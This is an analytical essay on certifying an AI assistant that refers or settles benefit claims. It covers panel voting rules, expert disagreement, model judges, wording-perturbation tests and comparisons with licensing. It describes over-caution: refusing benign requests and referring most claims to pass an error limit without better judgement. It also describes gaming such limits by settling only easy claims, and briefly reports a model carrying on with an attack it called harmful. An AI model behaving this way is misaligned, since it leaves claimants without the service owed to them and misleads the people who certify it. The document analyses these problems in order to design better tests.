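| At least three object | 50 | 5% | 6.3% |
| At least two object | 120 | 12% | 13.8% |
| Anyone objects | 300 | 30% | 32.5% |

With a limit of 3%, the assistant passes if four of the five caseworkers must object and fails if three are enough. The model, the claims and the caseworkers' opinions are the same in both cases.

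This also happens with real data. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of the three judges had to object to a response, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough.

Under the four-of-five rule, a pass certifies that at most 3% of the assistant's decisions would draw objections from four or more members of such a panel. If the same five people judge every claim, the result describes only their opinions, however many claims they read. For the result to apply to caseworkers in general, the office would have to choose different panels at random from a defined group, such as all caseworkers in the region.

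Small panels also give unstable verdicts on disputed claims. If 60% of all caseworkers would object to a decision, a random panel of five counts it as a failure 34% of the time under the four-of-five rule and 68% of the time under the three-of-five rule. The overall rate can still be precise, because this variation averages out over many claims, but nobody should treat the panel's verdict on one disputed claim as the profession's view.

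### How far professionals agree

A panel is most useful if its members mostly agree, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model responses to messages the research team had written about mental health problems. They used the same rubric, with eight factors on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm.

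More careful reading would probably not have removed the disagreement. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points. In interviews, they explained their ratings with different clinical philosophies, which prioritised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. If two psychiatrists with different philosophies rate a response 1 and 5, the average is 3, which may be a rating that neither would defend.

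*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a closely related task. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. All three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time, and two of the three agreed in almost all other cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model using the same rubric agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

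The two studies use different statistics, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot provided crisis resources, and the most serious problem determined the rating. The clinicians also worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback between batches. Narrower questions probably made agreement easier, but they also make the panel's judgement more like a list of prohibitions.

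Larger groups of experts disagree too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The conversations involved serious mental health situations, and experts would presumably disagree less about routine benefit claims. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a standard psychiatric manual in which clinicians' chance-corrected agreement when diagnosing patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

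Using models as judges does not solve the problem. The three judges used by Zhang and colleagues rejected between 35.5% and 48.1% of the same 5,000 responses, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42. When a user asked how a bank assesses loan risk, the model gave a simplified example. One judge accepted the answer as clearly educational, while another rejected it as financial advice without a disclaimer. These are different interpretations of the rules, so correcting for scorer error would not show which one is right.

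Simple agreement rates can hide differences between scorers. If two scorers each accept 95% of responses at random, they still agree 90.5% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this effect in model judges that labelled most responses "safe". It concludes that model judges may be better suited to assessing clear safety signals than behaviour that depends on context.

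Judges can still agree on which model is better. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests shopping assistants on cases that a shop's policy leaves ambiguous and for which no human labels exist. Three judges from different model families scored 320 conversations and ranked the models in the same order by quality. Such a ranking can help an office choose between two assistants, but a certificate requires an absolute level of quality, on which judges agree less.

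### Comparison with caseworkers

Comparing the assistant with people makes it less necessary to fix such a level. The office could mix 1,000 referral decisions by the assistant with 1,000 by caseworkers, hide who made each one, and send them all to the panel. A strict panel would object more often to both. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percentage point, a pass certifies that the panel's objection rate for the assistant is less than 1 point above its rate for caseworkers, but not that either makes good decisions.

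*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in medicine. Five language models and ten physicians decided whether patients could care for themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, and needed a test or specialist. Three physicians read each original case, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. On average, GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians matched it 90.5% of the time.

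Two details of the design affect how to interpret this near-tie. If each physician's own vote counted towards the majority, the physicians had an advantage, and the 90.5% would mean that the three split on about 28% of decisions. The models also had an advantage, because each model's answer was the majority of three runs, while each physician gave one reading.

The models and physicians also made different errors despite their similar scores. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. At the benefits office, an assistant that refers too many simple claims could have the same total error rate as caseworkers who refer too few difficult ones, so the comparison should cover each kind of error separately.

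A panel of caseworkers may also favour decisions that look like its own. If the assistant asks for a document that the office doesn't usually request but that settles the claim faster, the panel may object simply because the step is unfamiliar.

### Details that should not matter

Testers can check whether the assistant makes the same decision when only an irrelevant detail changes, without having to establish which decision is right. For example, they could rewrite a claim in an angrier tone, keep all the facts, and compare the recommendations. A pass certifies that, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs, the changes they tried alter the decision no more often than the criterion permits.

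Suppose testers run each of 1,000 claims twice, once in a neutral tone and once in an angry one. The assistant settles the neutral version but refers the angry one for 70 claims, and refers the neutral version but settles the angry one for 20. Random variation between runs should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The difference of 50 in 1,000 claims therefore suggests that an angry tone raises the referral rate by about 5 percentage points.

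Published tests have found large effects of this kind. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote medical cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The colourful tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

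Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The average changes in accuracy were:

| Rater | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians were stable partly because the selection removed the cases on which their majority changed its mind. The models' drops are still informative, particularly the two largest. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may be steadier.

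Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Distress in a claimant's letter may be just the claimant's writing style, or it may be the only sign of an emergency. Consistency does not prove quality. An assistant that referred every claim would be perfectly consistent, and MedGemma was among the models least affected by rewording even though it had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

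### A limit on excess caution

An assistant that refers every claim would also pass any limit on wrong decisions, because it never makes a decision. If each claim takes staff 15 minutes, the office would have 5,000 hours of work a month, enough for more than 30 full-time caseworkers, and claimants would wait longer than before.

An assistant can meet a limit on wrong decisions by referring most claims instead of settling them, and this is harder to notice than referring every claim. Suppose the assistant would be wrong on 5% of claims if it settled them all. If it refers 90% of claims at random and settles the rest, its wrong decisions drop to 0.5% of all claims, which is within a 1% limit, although its judgement hasn't improved. Counting errors as a share of the claims it settles would give 5%, but the assistant could lower that figure too by settling only the easiest claims.

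The office therefore needs a separate limit on unnecessary referrals. It could collect claims that at least four of five caseworkers consider too simple to refer and allow the assistant to refer at most 10% of them. If the assistant referred no more than 38 claims in a sample of 500, the office could conclude with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. As with the limits for different severity classes, requiring the assistant to pass both tests does not increase the consumer's risk.

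Another method compares the cost of referring a claim to a person with the cost of a wrong decision. If a referral costs €10 in staff time and a wrong decision costs €200 (invented figures), the assistant should refer a claim whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. This requires it to estimate that chance well. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it. Models also varied widely in how readily they passed a decision to a person, even within one model family, and this was not associated with model size. Training one model to reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs led to nearly optimal decisions, including in areas outside its training. An office can't infer how cautious an assistant is from its general ability, but a provider may be able to correct its level of caution.

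*READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to set the referral rule before a formal test. The system acts alone when a score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case for review. The developer chooses the cheapest threshold at which reliability on development data exceeds the requirement by 5 percentage points, then freezes it. The margin is included because a threshold that only just meets the target on development data tends to fail on new cases.

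The reliability estimate also depends on how often caseworkers are assumed to make mistakes. If the office assumes they never do, referring every claim gives an estimate of perfect reliability, but if they are actually wrong on 3% of claims, the service as a whole fails on 3%. The office could measure this error rate instead of assuming it by following referred claims to their final decision.

Excess caution is common in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused to give a study plan for synthetic biology because of an overcautious safety filter. But more caution does not always make a model safer. In the medical comparison, DeepSeek-R1 often recommended unnecessary visits and tests while missing some that patients needed.

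### Whether such limits encourage rule-following

Developers will train their models to pass the tests that matter, and clear rules are the easiest to train for. If a test caps the total share of claims the assistant refers, the assistant might in effect learn a quota and refer too few in a month when a factory closure brings in many complicated claims. A limit on referrals of simple claims avoids this, because the assistant can still refer as many difficult claims as it needs to.

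*Model Integrity and Character* objects more broadly to compliance as a goal, arguing that AI systems will face situations no rulebook anticipated. It contrasts OpenAI's specification, which it describes as a long list of binary rules, with Anthropic's attempt to describe a character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the character it aims for to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job.

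Letting a model decide how to balance conflicting principles makes conformity testing harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticises Anthropic for allowing this, because it leaves the intended behaviour unspecified. A tester can't count departures from behaviour that nobody has specified, so a developer gives up some testability in return for flexibility.

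There is little direct evidence that testing makes models more rigid. In the CPR example, judges penalised a helpful answer, but the example does not show that any model became less helpful as a result. However, Ahmed and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use such written rules as training signals, so a wording error in a test could become an error in the model.

The risk also depends on the kind of test. Tests based on prohibitions favour models that follow rules literally, while a panel that judges the whole decision can accept a step nobody expected. The office could keep prohibitions for the few referrals it considers essential and have a panel judge the rest. It would then have to accept more disagreement between scorers and pay for more human labels.

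### What a rate leaves open

Whichever method the office chooses, the result describes a group of decisions. Suppose the assistant settles a self-employed musician's claim without referring it, and the musician believes that a caseworker would have noticed something. Someone has to read the file to find out whether the decision was right, because a certified failure rate of 1% applies only to the group as a whole. The same claim may also belong to a group with a failure rate of 0.2% and to another, such as claims with irregular income, with a rate of 5%.

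It is also hard to infer an assistant's reasons from a rate. An assistant might refer claims because they are long, and do well in the test because long claims are often complicated. It would then fail a claimant who described a serious problem in two sentences. Testers can look for this by shortening claims without removing any facts, but only if they suspect that length matters. Asking the assistant for its reasons is unreliable. In the replayed cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 often wrote that an attack would harm a real person but continued with it.

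The assistant's handling of unfamiliar claims is the hardest to certify. Even if a random sample includes a claim with some very unusual feature, a single result reveals almost nothing about how the assistant handles such claims in general. Yet an office most needs good judgement in these cases, because its rules were written for other situations. Testing with claims invented by experts may expose a fault, but it cannot establish a failure rate for situations that nobody has imagined.

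### The comparison with professional licences

One reply is that people aren't held to a higher standard. A medical licence doesn't certify that a doctor will get every diagnosis right, reach each one for good reasons, or cope with a new disease. Examiners infer a candidate's competence from a small sample of work, and few caseworkers have had to process 5,990 claims without a serious mistake before starting the job.

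The reply is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a certificate provide certainty. It is a weaker argument that a pass means the same for a model as for a person, mainly because every copy of a model makes the same kinds of mistake.

Suppose a new regulation affects 200 claims a month, and the office has 40 caseworkers who share them equally. If each caseworker has an independent 5% chance of misreading the regulation, an average of 10 claims a month go wrong, and colleagues who read it correctly may notice the errors. If the assistant handles all the claims using a single reading of the regulation, and that reading has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is also 10, but there is a 5% chance that all 200 go wrong. Other offices that use the same model may make the same mistake at the same time.

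Buyl and colleagues similarly contrast models with judges. Legal precedent develops gradually through individual cases, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a model's way of weighing principles can be "instantly replicated across millions of interactions". For this reason, they call for statistical measures of how models use their discretion.

Identical copies also have advantages. A test of one copy of a model covers all the others, whereas an examination covers only one doctor, so even an expensive test costs little per decision. A correction can reach every office at once. The copies may also treat similar claims more alike than 40 caseworkers would. Correlation is therefore more a reason for stricter limits and quick ways to suspend the system than a reason not to certify it.

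The comparison has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the number of copies. Examiners can infer a lot from a small sample because human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who recognises a heart attack from a calm description will usually recognise it from an agitated one. Two of the models in the triage study lost 13 points or more when the wording changed, so their success on one version of a case was weaker evidence that they would succeed on another.

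Licensing also involves more than an examination. Doctors train for years under supervision, can lose their licence and can be taken to court over their mistakes. The nearest equivalents for the assistant are a supervised pilot, continued audits and a provider that is liable for failures. An office that relies on the comparison should therefore have these as well as the test.

### Whether appropriateness is measurable

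Nessler and colleagues see no special difficulty here. They list the "appropriateness of output statements" with fairness and gender bias as properties that testers can measure by drawing random cases and counting satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. A strong point in favour of their position is that, once the office has settled on a panel and a rule, the share of referral decisions that fail is as real as the share of scales that give wrong readings, and the same sampling plans apply. Refusing to measure it would leave claimants with only the provider's assurances.

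Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would object that the rule already contains the difficult value judgement. Even an ordinary accuracy score treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. European standards bodies, they note, usually avoid hard questions of value, so a standard is unlikely to decide how much delay to simple claims is worth accepting to catch one more problem. Jafari and colleagues go further and recommend preserving disagreement between experts, because averaging their judgements can erase the principles behind them.

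One difference between a scale and the assistant supports the critics. People who disagree about a scale can settle the matter with a more accurate one, but caseworkers who disagree about a referral may all have read the file correctly and still differ about what matters more. Testers can measure how many caseworkers object, but not how many objections should count.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority make the value choice and that testers then verify the result. This is less straightforward for discretion than for ordinary errors, because the authority would have to choose who sits on the panel, how many objections count as a failure and how much caution is too much, as well as the permitted failure rate. It could still make these choices openly and require providers to report the full count of objections, so that anyone could see whether the verdict depends on the rule chosen.

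Some assistants would pass under any voting rule, because their upper bound would stay below 3% even if a single objection counted as a failure. The assistant in the panel example passes with a bound of 2.9% if a failure requires objections from four caseworkers, but fails with a bound of 6.3% if three are enough. Its certificate should state which rule applied and who chose it.
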